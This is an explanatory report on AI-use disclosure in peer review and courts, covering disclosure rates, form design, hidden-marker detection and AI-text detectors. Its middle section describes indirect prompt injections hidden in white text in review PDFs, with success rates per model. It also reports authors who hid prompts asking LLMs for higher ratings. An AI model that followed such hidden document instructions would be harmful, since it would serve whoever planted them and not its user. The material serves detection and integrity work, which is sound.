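He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the methods and acknowledgements sections of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Authors disclosed that AI had helped with the writing in only 76 of them, about 0.1 percent. The rate had risen to 0.43 percent by the first quarter of 2025, but He and Bu estimate that about 40 papers in that quarter showed statistical signs of AI use for every one in which authors disclosed it.

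The 0.1 percent is not a compliance rate, because the sample includes papers written without AI and papers in journals with no disclosure rule. Some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form, where He and Bu's search would have missed them. Their method also can't distinguish polishing, which many publishers exempt, from drafting.

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, came closer to measuring compliance. They ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*, which has a disclosure policy. It flagged 195 articles, and six of those (3.1 percent) contained a disclosure that an LLM was used for the writing. But the detector missed nine of the 15 articles that contained such a disclosure, perhaps because the LLM was used only lightly.

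Journals get more disclosures when they ask every author about AI use. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) covers 49 BMJ Group journals after the publisher made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covers 13 JAMA Network journals, which ask reviewers as well as authors. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found much higher disclosure rates in computer science.

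Since late 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required lawyers and litigants to declare AI-generated content in their filings, but they rarely do. In CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*, Chief Justice Paul Crampton counts "only three or four" declarations among almost 28,000 filings in 2024.

| Who | Where | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Papers published since 2023, in He and Bu's sample | 0.1% |
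| Authors | JAMA Network submissions, 2023 to 2025 | 2.7% |
| Authors | BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | 5.7% |
| Authors | Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference | 40% |
| Authors | ICLR 2026 submissions | 64% |
| Lawyers and litigants | Federal Court of Canada filings, 2024 | About 0.01% |
| Evaluators | Reviewers for *JAMA Network Open* | 0.9% |

A low disclosure rate doesn't prove that people are lying. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7 percent with surveys in which 50 to 76 percent of researchers reported using AI, but a researcher who uses AI may not have used it on a particular paper. Crampton allowed that lawyers might not be using AI or might not know about the rule. The first explanation became harder to believe by October 2025, when the chief justice said that more than half the room put their hands up when someone at a conference asks who uses AI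 (Schmitz, 2025, *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*).

A high disclosure rate can mislead too. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5 percent disclosed help with editing the paper and only 2.1 percent disclosed AI-generated data sets. The 109 researchers Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed thought it far more necessary to disclose AI-generated data sets than editing help. Authors use AI more often for editing, but they also have less to lose by admitting it.

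There is little data on evaluators. The 0.9 percent was the highest reviewer rate that Perlis and colleagues reported for any journal, and they suggest that reviewers may have kept quiet because JAMA's guidance forbids such use, so answering "yes" would have meant admitting a violation. By contrast, in an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5 percent of the ICML reviewers working under the conservative policy said they had used an LLM. In a survey by the publisher Frontiers, reported in NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), more than half of roughly 1,600 researchers said they had used AI for peer review at some point.

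The American Association for Cancer Research checked for AI use directly instead of relying on disclosure. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on submissions to the association's ten journals. In 2024 it found AI text in 23 percent of authors' abstracts and 4.8 percent of reviewers' comments, although the journals had prohibited reviewers from using generative AI since late 2023. Detections in reviewers' comments dropped from 46 to 34 in the quarter after the ban, then began rising again.

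### Why people keep quiet

People often lose trust when they disclose AI use. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which participants judged supervisors, professors, analysts and others. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not, apparently because the work seemed less legitimate. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference. The effect was weaker, but still present, among participants who liked technology.

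People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. In a plain-language article, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can make a mandatory policy work if an institution enforces it strictly. How strict enforcement must be depends on how much trust people lose in each case. If a reviewer would lose 10 points of an editor's trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed, a reviewer who cares only about reputation will keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. That chance is probably far lower when a duty to disclose comes with no checks.

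The penalty may depend on what people disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which people read research abstracts. Readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text had come from, while disclosure settled suspicions and increased trust. Readers gave the highest clarity ratings to abstracts labelled as written by a person and edited by an LLM, and the lowest quality and trust ratings to those labelled as entirely LLM-written. A reviewer who had help only with wording therefore has a reason to want a precise disclosure form, because an editor who reads a vague admission may assume the LLM wrote the whole review.

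Surveys of workers suggest that concealment is common. In a survey of more than 1,000 US workers, 48.8 percent admitted hiding their AI use to avoid judgment, as did 53.4 percent of top executives (Fortune, 2025). HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that in a larger international survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57 percent of workers had avoided revealing AI use or had not been transparent about it. However, the software company Atlassian found that about three in four US knowledge workers were open about AI with their managers and peers. These findings are compatible, since someone can talk openly about using AI and still not mention it when handing in a particular report.

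In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) offer a more useful distinction for rule writers, between how much of the work AI did and whether the worker can stand behind the result. They used an LLM to classify 1,250 interviews with workers about AI. Workers freely hid how much of the work the AI had done. Where the subject came up, 82.4 percent of the accounts involved creating or allowing this concealment. But many workers were careful about whether they could stand behind the result. Scientists especially described checking references and refusing to sign material they had not verified.

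Van Nuenen and colleagues predict that people will respond to universal disclosure rules with compliant statements while continuing to conceal their AI use. Their findings suggest that people will answer more honestly when asked what they checked than when asked how much work the AI did.

### Four forms of the duty

Suppose a reviewer asks an LLM to list a paper's weaknesses and copies the list, including a reference that does not exist. The reviewer could lie about this on any disclosure form, but some lies are much easier to prove than others.

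| Form | The reviewer's false statement | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no box | "I did not use AI." | Evidence of any AI use, such as a chatbot's words left in the review |
| Free-text statement | "I used AI to improve my grammar." | Evidence that the AI did more than that, such as the chat record |
| Task-by-task form | "Finding weaknesses: no AI used." | Evidence that the AI did this task, such as the chat record |
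| Signed certificate | "I have opened and checked every source I cite." | The missing reference |

A yes-or-no box requires the least proof of AI use, but a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. One professor told Ahmetoglu and colleagues that declaring help with language "would never cross my mind", then remembered having AI write paper titles. Another researcher realised only while filling in a detailed form that translation tools and advanced grammar checkers might count as AI use. Either could have ticked "no" without meaning to deceive.

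A free-text disclosure lets people choose what to leave out. Mohapatra and Pruthi found 95 ICLR submissions with the same word-for-word statement that an LLM had polished the writing and had played no part in the ideas or methods. Shared authors did not explain the repetition. The statement may be true of all 95 papers. The repetition proves only that authors copied their disclosure. A conference would need evidence about each paper to show that its disclosure was false.

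A task-by-task form makes omissions harder to excuse. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built one called DAISY, which lists six activities, such as brainstorming, drafting and coding, with a level of AI support for each, and has fields for the tool, the data entered and the checks made. They asked 31 academics to write a disclosure for one of their own papers, first unaided and then with DAISY. They scored each statement on six points drawn from publishers' policies, including the tool's name, the purpose and the extent of use. The average score rose from 1.9 unaided to 4.4 with DAISY.

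One participant's unaided statement mentioned only grammar edits. With DAISY, the same person also disclosed that AI had drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures. Participants were no less comfortable with the fuller statements. But everyone wrote the unaided version first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A complete statement can still be false, because someone who wants to lie can mark every activity "none".

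If reviewers sign a certificate about their sources, the editor does not need to find out whether they used AI. The reviewer in the example signed a statement about a source that nobody could have opened. But the certificate doesn't cover the reviewer's opinions, and a reviewer who signs it after citing real papers without opening them will probably not be caught.

In *Hussein v Canada* (2025), the Canadian Federal Court ordered a lawyer to personally pay $100 in costs for undeclared AI use, its first such order. The case shows how much detection depends on a visible error. Schmitz reports that the court discovered the AI use because of two fake citations. *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, quotes the judge's finding that the lawyer's failure to reveal the AI use until after four directions from the court amounted to "an attempt to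 mislead the Court".

### Disclosure for readers' benefit

PREreview, a website where researchers publish reviews of preprints (papers that have not yet been through journal review), wants readers to know who or what wrote each review. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that the site's policy should make AI use clear "without being punitive". PREreview puts an "AI-supported review" label near the top of a review with declared AI use, places the review in the public domain, and leaves it off the reviewer's ORCID record, a public list of a researcher's work.

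PREreview requires reviewers who use AI to translate or clean up all their reviews to declare it. Reviewers do not have to declare occasionally using AI to polish a few sentences, because PREreview worries that readers would hold the declaration against people writing in a second language.

The label suits this aim because it lets readers decide how far to trust the review. The loss of credit is more questionable. PREreview argues, fairly, that it can't accurately credit someone as the author of AI-generated content. But this means that reviewers lose credit if they declare AI use and keep it if they conceal that use without being caught. Concealment violates the code of conduct, and staff investigate signs of it, such as several long reviews with the same structure in a short time. However, someone who publishes one AI-written review a month would not show that pattern.

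### A poor clause and a better one

Suppose a journal lets reviewers use AI in any way that keeps the manuscript confidential, provided they disclose it. The clause on the left resembles many existing policies, and the text on the right is a form that the reviewer signs and submits with the review.

| Poor clause | Better clause |
|---|---|
| "Reviewers must disclose any significant use of AI." | "I have marked each task 'AI used' or 'AI not used': understanding the paper; finding related work; checking proofs, data or code; finding strengths and weaknesses; choosing a recommendation; drafting text; editing or translating my own text." |
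| No definition of AI | "'AI' means any tool that generated, rewrote or translated text or code for me. Correcting the spelling of single words does not count." |
| "They should describe how they used it." | "For each task marked 'AI used', I have named the tool and listed the numbered comments it affected." |
| "Reviewers remain responsible for their reviews." | "I have opened every source I cite and confirmed that it supports my point. For every error I report, I have given its location in the paper and checked it there." |
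| "Failure to disclose may constitute misconduct." | "The journal will not penalise me for a use I declare here. I may correct this form until the editor asks me about it. After that, a knowingly false answer is misconduct." |

The list of tasks replaces "significant", a word that lets each reviewer set their own threshold. It includes editing because an exemption for minor edits would again let reviewers decide what counts. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, the research literacy specialist Alex Glynn criticises publishers for exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary. PREreview's worry about bias still applies, so the journal should not show authors the reviewer's answer about editing and translation. Similarly, Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding authors' disclosures of language help while the paper is under review.

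The definition depends on what the tool did, because product categories go out of date. According to the legal site Mondaq, the Federal Court exempts software that cannot generate new content and gives document editing as an example. However, many document editors can now write whole paragraphs.

Naming the tool lets the journal check whether that tool keeps manuscripts confidential. Listing the affected comments shows the editor where to look more closely. The Federal Court's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) similarly requires parties to declare whether AI helped with the whole document or only with particular paragraphs. Crampton told Schmitz that the declaration was meant to let the other side pay more attention to the citations and evidence.

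The largest change replaces "Reviewers remain responsible," which only describes a status, with "I have opened every source I cite," which could be false. Reviewers must also give the location of each error they allege, so the editor has something to check even when a review cites no sources.

The promise not to penalise declared uses gives people less reason to hide them, and the chance to correct the form protects people who forgot something. The promise can't remove the whole trust penalty, because an editor who learns that an LLM chose the recommendation should give it less weight, which is the point of asking. The promise also works only for permitted uses. A journal that bans some tasks should put the ban in a separate clause, and JAMA's reviewer figures suggest that it shouldn't expect the form to reveal breaches.

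The better clause takes longer to complete. Ahmetoglu and colleagues estimate that DAISY takes five to ten minutes, so a reviewer with six papers could spend up to an hour if each required a form of similar length. A journal could save most of that time by showing the follow-up questions only for tasks marked "AI used".

Even this clause will not catch a reviewer who has an LLM find the weaknesses, checks that the references are real, and marks the task "AI not used". The journal needs evidence from outside the reviewer's control to prove that answer false.

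## Planting hidden markers in the documents under review

Reviewers choose their own AI tools and fill in their own disclosure forms, but the conference gives them the paper. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisers can use this control by hiding an instruction in the file for an LLM to include a random phrase in its output. The phrase serves as a marker. ICML adapted this method to enforce its conservative policy.

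### How the method works

For each paper, the organisers draw a phrase at random from a long list. If they draw the made-up citation "Kunz et al. (2018)", they add an instruction to the PDF for an LLM to begin its review with "Following Kunz et al. (2018), this paper". The instruction is in white type on a white page, so people don't notice it, but an LLM processes it along with the rest of the text. When the reviews come in, the organisers search them for the citation. In one example from Rao and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received this instruction and began its review with those words.

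Security researchers call such a line an indirect prompt injection. They usually study it as an attack, because it gets an LLM to follow instructions from someone other than its user.

Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of marker. The first is an opening for the review, built from five slots with 2, 5, 5, 4 and 6 options, which gives 1,200 combinations. The second is a technical term from the 1,000 least common keywords among papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The third is an invented citation that combines one of 9,999 common American surnames with one of 11 years.

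| Marker | Example | Possible phrases | LLM reviews that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "This article focuses on the key topic" | 1,200 | 80–96% |
| Technical term | "hidden confounding" | 1,000 | 45–95% |
| Invented citation | "Kunz et al. (2018)" | 109,989 | 95–100% |

The percentages come from tests that used white type and four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model reviewed up to 100 ICLR papers. The invented citation did best, averaging 98.6 percent, and it usually remained when a second LLM reworded the review. It also worked in 89 percent of the reviews GPT-4o wrote of 52 NSF grant proposals.

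Other ways of hiding the instruction were less reliable. One used a font whose displayed characters differ from those the LLM reads, which worked nearly every time with ChatGPT but almost never with Gemini. Organisers therefore need to test their markers on the models that reviewers currently use. ICML did this shortly before its January 2026 submission deadline, and Agarwal and colleagues report success rates above 80 percent for most of the leading models.

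### Why the phrase must be random

It would be simpler to look for words that LLMs use often and people seldom use. Suppose that only 1 percent of past human reviews contain the word "commendable", and a conference flags every review that does. The false positive rate would average 1 percent across all reviewers, but someone who habitually uses the word would be falsely accused after almost every review. The 1 percent figure may also be out of date, since people's vocabulary changes, partly because they read so much LLM text.

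A random draw avoids these problems. Suppose an honest reviewer mentions a real paper, "Smith et al. (2019)", which is on the list of possible citations. The organisers drew the marker at random and the reviewer didn't know the result, so the probability that the two match is 1 in 109,989. If the review contains five citations from the list, the probability rises to 5 in 109,989.

The reviewer's style affects only the number of listed phrases in the review, which the organisers can count, so they don't have to assume anything about how people normally write or whether this reviewer is typical.

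A review that contained every phrase on the list would contain the marker whichever phrase was drawn, so finding it there would mean nothing. For a single review, Rao and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of listed phrases, *k*, and do not flag a review that contains more. With *N* phrases on the list, the false positive rate is then at most *k*/*N*. If the marker has to appear at a fixed place, such as the beginning, only one phrase can fit there, so the rate is at most 1/*N*.

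### Controlling the error across a whole conference

A conference that checks thousands of reviews needs a stricter standard than a low error rate for each one. Suppose all *n* reviews under examination are honest, and let *Fᵢ* be the event that the test flags review *i*. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that at least one of these events happens:

FWER = P(*F₁* or *F₂* or … or *Fₙ*)

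The standard way to limit this rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk equally among the tests. With 10,000 reviews and a limit of 5 percent, the probability of a false flag for each review must be no more than 0.05/10,000, or 1 in 200,000. But a review that contains just one listed citation has a 1 in 109,989 chance of matching the draw, which is too high. The correction would therefore stop the organisers from flagging anyone, even a reviewer whose text begins with exactly the planted words. The openings and technical terms miss the threshold by much more because their lists are so short. A common refinement, the Holm-Bonferroni method, also fails because its first step uses the same threshold.

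The Bonferroni correction wastes most of the permitted risk. An honest review with no listed phrases can never match the draw, so there is no point in reserving a share of the risk for it. Rao and colleagues add up only the risk that is actually present. If review *i* contains *mᵢ* of the *N* listed phrases, its chance of matching is *mᵢ*/*N*. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so:

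FWER ≤ (*m₁* + *m₂* + … + *mₙ*) / *N*

This holds even when several reviewers receive the same marked paper, because the sum does not require the events to be independent.

The procedure follows from the formula:

1. Count the listed phrases in each review and add up the counts.
2. Compare the total with *αN*, where *α* is the highest acceptable family-wise error rate.
3. If the total is too high, set aside the reviews with the most listed phrases, or the phrases that occur in the most reviews, until it is low enough.
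4. Look up which phrase belongs to which paper, and flag every remaining review that contains its own marker.

The order matters because organisers who knew the draw while deciding what to set aside could keep the reviews that matched, and the bound would no longer hold.

Rao and colleagues tried this on 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The reviews averaged 0.032 listed citations each, or about 320 in total. The family-wise error rate was therefore at most 320/109,989, or about 0.3 percent, without setting anything aside. To measure how many breaches the test would catch, they added 100 LLM-written reviews that contained markers.

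| Marker | Listed phrases per honest review | Limit on the family-wise error rate | Marked reviews caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 0.032 | 1% | 100% |
| Invented citation | 0.032 | 0.1% | 92% |
| Opening | 0.012 | 5% | 44% |
| Technical term | 4.6 | 5% | 4% |

The test flagged no honest reviews in any of these cases, but the two shorter lists made it much weaker. With 1,200 openings and a 5 percent limit, the total count cannot exceed 60, and the 100 marked reviews alone are more than that. The technical terms were also too common, since nearly every honest review contained some of them. If the organisers had skipped the counting and flagged every review that contained its drawn term, they would have accused about 40 honest reviewers. A good list is therefore long and consists of phrases that reviewers rarely write.

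### What ICML did in 2026

ICML used a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two for each paper. The test flagged a review only if it contained both. A person then checked every flagged review to make sure the reviewer had not just noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. Under the conservative policy, ICML found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers, and the resulting penalties included the 497 paper rejections.

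Agarwal and colleagues first reassured reviewers that the chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases was below one in ten billion. That number understates the overall risk of a false flag, because a review contains many pairs of phrases and ICML checked tens of thousands of reviews. Eight days later they added a more useful figure, a family-wise error rate of 0.0001. This means that if every reviewer had obeyed the conservative policy, the chance of wrongly flagging even one review would have been 1 in 10,000.

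The announcement does not show the calculation, but an illustration gives a similar result. Suppose an honest review happens to contain *k* of the 170,000 phrases. The first drawn phrase is among them with probability *k*/170,000, and if it is, the second is too with probability about (*k* − 1)/170,000. The chance that the review contains both is therefore about *k*(*k* − 1)/170,000². If each of the roughly 53,000 conservative-policy reviews contained seven listed phrases, the chance of any such match would be at most about 0.00008. With eight phrases each, it would be at most about 0.0001.

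The second phrase greatly reduces the risk of flagging honest reviews. With eight listed phrases per review and only one drawn phrase, ICML could have expected to flag two or three honest reviews. Unusually long reviews need attention because they can contain many listed phrases, and the risk grows roughly with the square of *k*. One review with 100 listed phrases adds as much risk as about 180 reviews with eight.

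Kim and colleagues report that the test flagged about 1.5 percent of the conservative-policy reviews, compared with about 2.9 percent of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. Chance matches should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference is further evidence that the test responds to LLM use. (Kim and colleagues describe the markers as a feature of conservative-policy papers, but Agarwal and colleagues say that ICML marked every paper. The flags under the permissive policy support the second account.)

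The permissive group also shows how much LLM use the test misses. In the anonymous survey, 91.5 percent of reviewers under that policy said they had used an LLM, mostly in ways that would not put a planted phrase into the review. A review without a marker is therefore very weak evidence that its writer avoided AI. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), which adapts the method to student assignments, likewise does not treat a missing marker as proof of authentic work.

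### What a flag proves

A flag is strong evidence that an LLM processed the marked file and that some of its output ended up in the review. That was enough to establish a breach of ICML's conservative policy. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

A flag does not show that the reviewer delegated their judgment. One reviewer might upload a paper to an LLM, ask for a review and submit the answer unread. Another might spend a day on the paper, write two pages of criticism, and then upload both documents and ask the LLM to tidy the English. Both reviews may contain the marker, but only the first reviewer let the LLM decide what was wrong with the paper.

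ICML's permissive policy allowed a reviewer to upload the paper to ask clarifying questions and later ask for help polishing the review in the same conversation. This could produce a marker in the review. ICML took no action on flags under that policy.

The LessWrong post *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more* says it is reasonable to suspect that the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their conservative-policy reviews flagged had effectively outsourced the thinking to a chatbot. That may well be true of many of them, but repeated flags mainly show a habit, and the careful reviewer in the example would also be flagged on every paper. An editor would need the reviewer's notes, or answers to questions about the paper, to tell careful reviewers from those who outsourced the thinking.

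The family-wise error rate also covers only markers that appear by coincidence, and they can appear for other innocent reasons. Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, hid an instruction in white text in a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution, telling an LLM to include the word "Madagascar". The word appeared in the answers of 32 of 35 students, according to the Korean news report *시험지에 '이 방법'으로 함정 숨겨놨더니⋯AI 쓴 학생 줄줄이 적발* (설, 2026). Hardly anyone would use that word there by chance, but Gibson restored one student's marks after an appeal about how the white text displayed in dark mode. Someone who can see the instruction might take it for part of the question and follow it. ICML's human check was meant to catch a similar problem, and a chance to respond would help in cases that a checker can't recognise from the text alone.

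Markers are therefore best suited to rules that forbid the upload itself. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook forbids reviewers from sharing any information about submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs", and the conference planted hidden instructions to enforce this. The NIH has a similar ban and could use the same method, since it also supplies the documents. Before acting on a flag, it would have to check whether the reviewer had permission to use AI for accessibility. An institution that provides its own LLM should give that tool unmarked copies, so that reviewers who use it as intended aren't flagged.

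Under a disclosure rule, a marker that appears in a review can be evidence against a reviewer who ticked "AI not used" for every task. But if the reviewer admitted using an LLM for editing and denied using it to find weaknesses, the marker can't show whether the denial is true.

Courts would have more trouble using markers because the parties write the documents and the court has to preserve them as filed. A party that hid an instruction in its own brief would be secretly trying to influence any AI tool the judge used, even if it only wanted to catch the judge using one.

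### Is it wrong to trick reviewers?

The hidden instructions at NeurIPS 2026 angered some reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that "a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" that reviewing depends on, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

The organisers do conceal something from reviewers, including honest ones, but the trap is mild. It only reveals an upload after a reviewer has chosen to make it. It doesn't tempt anyone to upload a paper or change what an honest reviewer reads. Editors similarly run plagiarism checks on every author without meaning to accuse them all.

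Organisers can remove most of the deception by telling reviewers in advance that files may contain markers. An announcement also warns people who want to avoid detection, but ICML's test still caught hundreds of people even though the existence of its markers was public for almost the entire review period.

Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for its use. Several respondents to the ICML survey also praised it but argued that it was "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Shah is not a neutral judge of the reaction, and the survey excluded the people ICML had caught.

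Auer's experience points to a more serious problem, harm to innocent authors. Auer found the hidden text in a paper, assumed its authors had planted it, and initially rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading an online discussion about it. The assumption was reasonable, because some authors do try to manipulate LLM reviewers. When Rao and colleagues hid a request for a rating of 9 or 10 in 50 papers, the average LLM rating rose from 7.0 to 8.2.

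NeurIPS said it replied to every reviewer who noticed the hidden text and told them not to penalise the paper. That doesn't help if a reviewer marks the paper down without reporting the text. Conferences should tell all reviewers beforehand that the organisers may have added hidden text, and ask them to report anything they find without changing their scores.

*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) reports that some authors have begun planting prompts in their papers to expose LLM-written reviews. Their frustration is understandable, especially when editors ignore complaints, but an author's marker is much weaker evidence because the editor can't confirm that the author drew the phrase at random before seeing the review. NeurIPS sensibly prohibits authors from attempting any prompt injection, since reviewers can't be expected to work out which hidden lines are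 well meant.

The randomness of an organiser's markers can also be hard to verify. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told The Transmitter that the same prompt appeared in all four papers she reviewed for NeurIPS. One of the telltale phrases, according to the article, was "The claims of the paper". If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, it lost the main protection of a random draw, because a reviewer who often writes "the claims of the paper" could match repeatedly. NeurIPS may have used a better procedure, but it declined to discuss the details. A conference can publish the length of its list and its family-wise error rate, as ICML did, without revealing any phrases.

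### Markers that do less damage

A marker can make a review worse. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, the hidden instruction was to say that the paper cited "Peart et al. (2016)", and the resulting review criticised the paper for citing irrelevant work. In another, the instruction was to include the term "weak supervised learning", and ChatGPT wrote that the paper had not properly explored it. If the reviewer doesn't notice, the authors have to answer a criticism that the organisers' marker caused.

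This is especially unfair to reviewers whom ICML's permissive policy allowed to upload the paper. ICML could have avoided the problem by giving those reviewers unmarked files, but then it would have had no flags from the permissive group to compare with the others.

*SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes using true statements about the paper under review as markers. For each paper, the researchers select 24 facts that LLM reviews seldom mention and arrange them in 12 pairs. A code of 12 zeros and ones picks one fact from each pair, and an instruction hidden in the paper tells the LLM to include those facts in its review without changing its score or criticisms. Another model then reads the review and decides which fact from each pair appears. It ignores pairs where neither fact appears or the evidence is unclear, and a score measures how well the rest match the code.

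A review marked in this way should contain no false citations or irrelevant terms, but the method gives honest reviewers less protection. Each code has six zeros and six ones, so there are only 924 possible codes. Even if the organisers drew the code at random, an honest review that mentioned one fact from every pair could have a 1 in 924 chance of matching it completely. Few honest reviewers would mention that many of the chosen facts, but this is an assumption about how people write, and Rao and colleagues' method does not need it. Zhang and colleagues also use LLM-written reviews to estimate how rare the facts are, and human reviewers may mention different things. Their markers could help an editor decide whom to question, but ICML's random phrases are a much safer basis for a penalty.

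## Using AI-text detectors and reading their errors

An AI-text detector uses only a text's wording, so it can be run on any review, even one from years ago, whereas a hidden marker works only in a file that the organisers prepared beforehand. But a detector's false positive rate, unlike a marker's, has to be measured in experiments, and it varies with the kind of text.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM writes by giving each possible next word a probability and usually picking a likely one. A detector can run a finished review through an LLM of its own and average the logarithms of those probabilities:

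score = (log *p₁* + log *p₂* + … + log *pₙ*) / *n*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigns to word *i* given the words before it. People choose less predictable words than AI does, so a high average suggests AI. The LogLikelihood detector uses this average as its score. Fast-DetectGPT compares each word's probability with those of alternative words, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models. None of the three is trained on examples of AI text, but someone has to choose the score above which a review counts as AI-written.

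The leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, are neural networks trained to distinguish a large collection of human texts from close counterparts written by LLMs. Both label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human".

Detectors of both kinds examine the wording, but a rule that allows AI only for polishing depends on where the ideas came from. Arabzadeh and Bagheri (2026) built a collection of 20,690 reviews to separate the source of a review's ideas from the source of its text. Chen, Chen and colleagues argue in *CoCoNUTS* that existing detectors rely mainly on style and therefore struggle to distinguish AI-polished writing from AI-generated content.

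### What happens to polished reviews

Saha and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong, using 50,156 reviews. They started with 3,499 reviews that people wrote for conferences in 2017 or earlier, and had LLMs review the same papers in three ways. One prompt contained only the paper and the conference's guidelines, and another added advice on good reviewing. In the third, the LLM expanded key points from a human review, as a reviewer might do with rough notes.

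The researchers also had LLMs polish the human reviews. They instructed the models to preserve the content and discarded any result more than 25 percent longer than the original. Another 2,000 reviews had gone through a tool for disguising AI text.

The table shows the percentage of reviews each detector labelled "AI" in the harder part of the collection. That part used five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and various prompts. A "Mixed" label does not count as "AI" here, which gives honest reviewers the benefit of the doubt.

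| Detector | AI, basic prompt | AI, added advice | AI, from key points | Human, AI-polished | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 99.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 95.8% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 40.9% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

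Pangram caught 98.3 percent of the fully AI-generated reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8 percent, counting the first two columns together. The two detectors that almost never flagged a polished review also missed most of the fully AI-generated ones.

Saha and colleagues read the polished reviews that the commercial detectors had labelled "AI" and confirmed that the LLM had added no technical content. The risk to an honest reviewer depended on which model did the polishing, which an editor would not know. Pangram flagged 0.5 percent of the reviews polished by GPT-5 but 5.5 percent of those polished by Qwen 3 30B, a smaller open-weight model.

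Translation causes similar errors. Saha and colleagues used ordinary translation software to translate human reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, and Pangram labelled at least 1 percent of the results "AI" in every test. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the developers of a later version, Pangram 4.1, list AI translations as outside its scope. A conference that lets reviewers write in their first language and then translate therefore can't rely on that version to judge their reviews.

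The researchers also tried to build a better detector for peer reviews. They generated 45 AI reviews of each paper and checked how closely a submitted review resembled them, but this method wrongly flagged at least 4 percent of polished reviews. A classifier they trained on peer reviews flagged only 1.4 percent when its training data included examples from the same models. When they left Qwen's reviews out of the training data, it flagged 11.5 percent of the reviews Qwen had polished. Reviewers start using new models as soon as they come out, so a conference would face this problem every year.

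In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) got better results with newer classifiers, which they trained on three groups of text: human, AI-polished and AI-generated. On Saha and colleagues' reviews, these classifiers identified 96.5 to 100 percent of the AI-written ones and mislabeled only 0.2 to 2.3 percent of the polished ones as AI-generated.

This improvement may not carry over to real reviews. When Huang and colleagues ran the classifiers on recent research papers, the classifiers labelled at most 1.1 percent of passages "polished" in any month, and up to 31.1 percent "AI-generated". The researchers suspect that people now use LLMs for much more than polishing. Alternatively, the classifiers may detect only the kind of polishing they were trained on, which came from a single prompt. If so, they would wrongly flag many authors who followed a polishing-only rule.

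### Why a total ban suffers less

If an institution lets reviewers use an LLM only for polishing and enforces that rule with Pangram, a reviewer who had an LLM fix only the English has about a 3 percent chance of being accused of breaking it. The reviewer has no good way to answer the accusation, because the detector correctly identified the wording as an LLM's.

Under a total ban, the same flag is correct, because polishing with an LLM breaks the rule. A ban must protect people who used no LLM from false accusations, and Pangram flagged none of their reviews. Saha and colleagues note that these old reviews may have been in Pangram's training data, which would make this result too optimistic. But Pangram's developer reports a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 on human text, so the true rate is probably still low.

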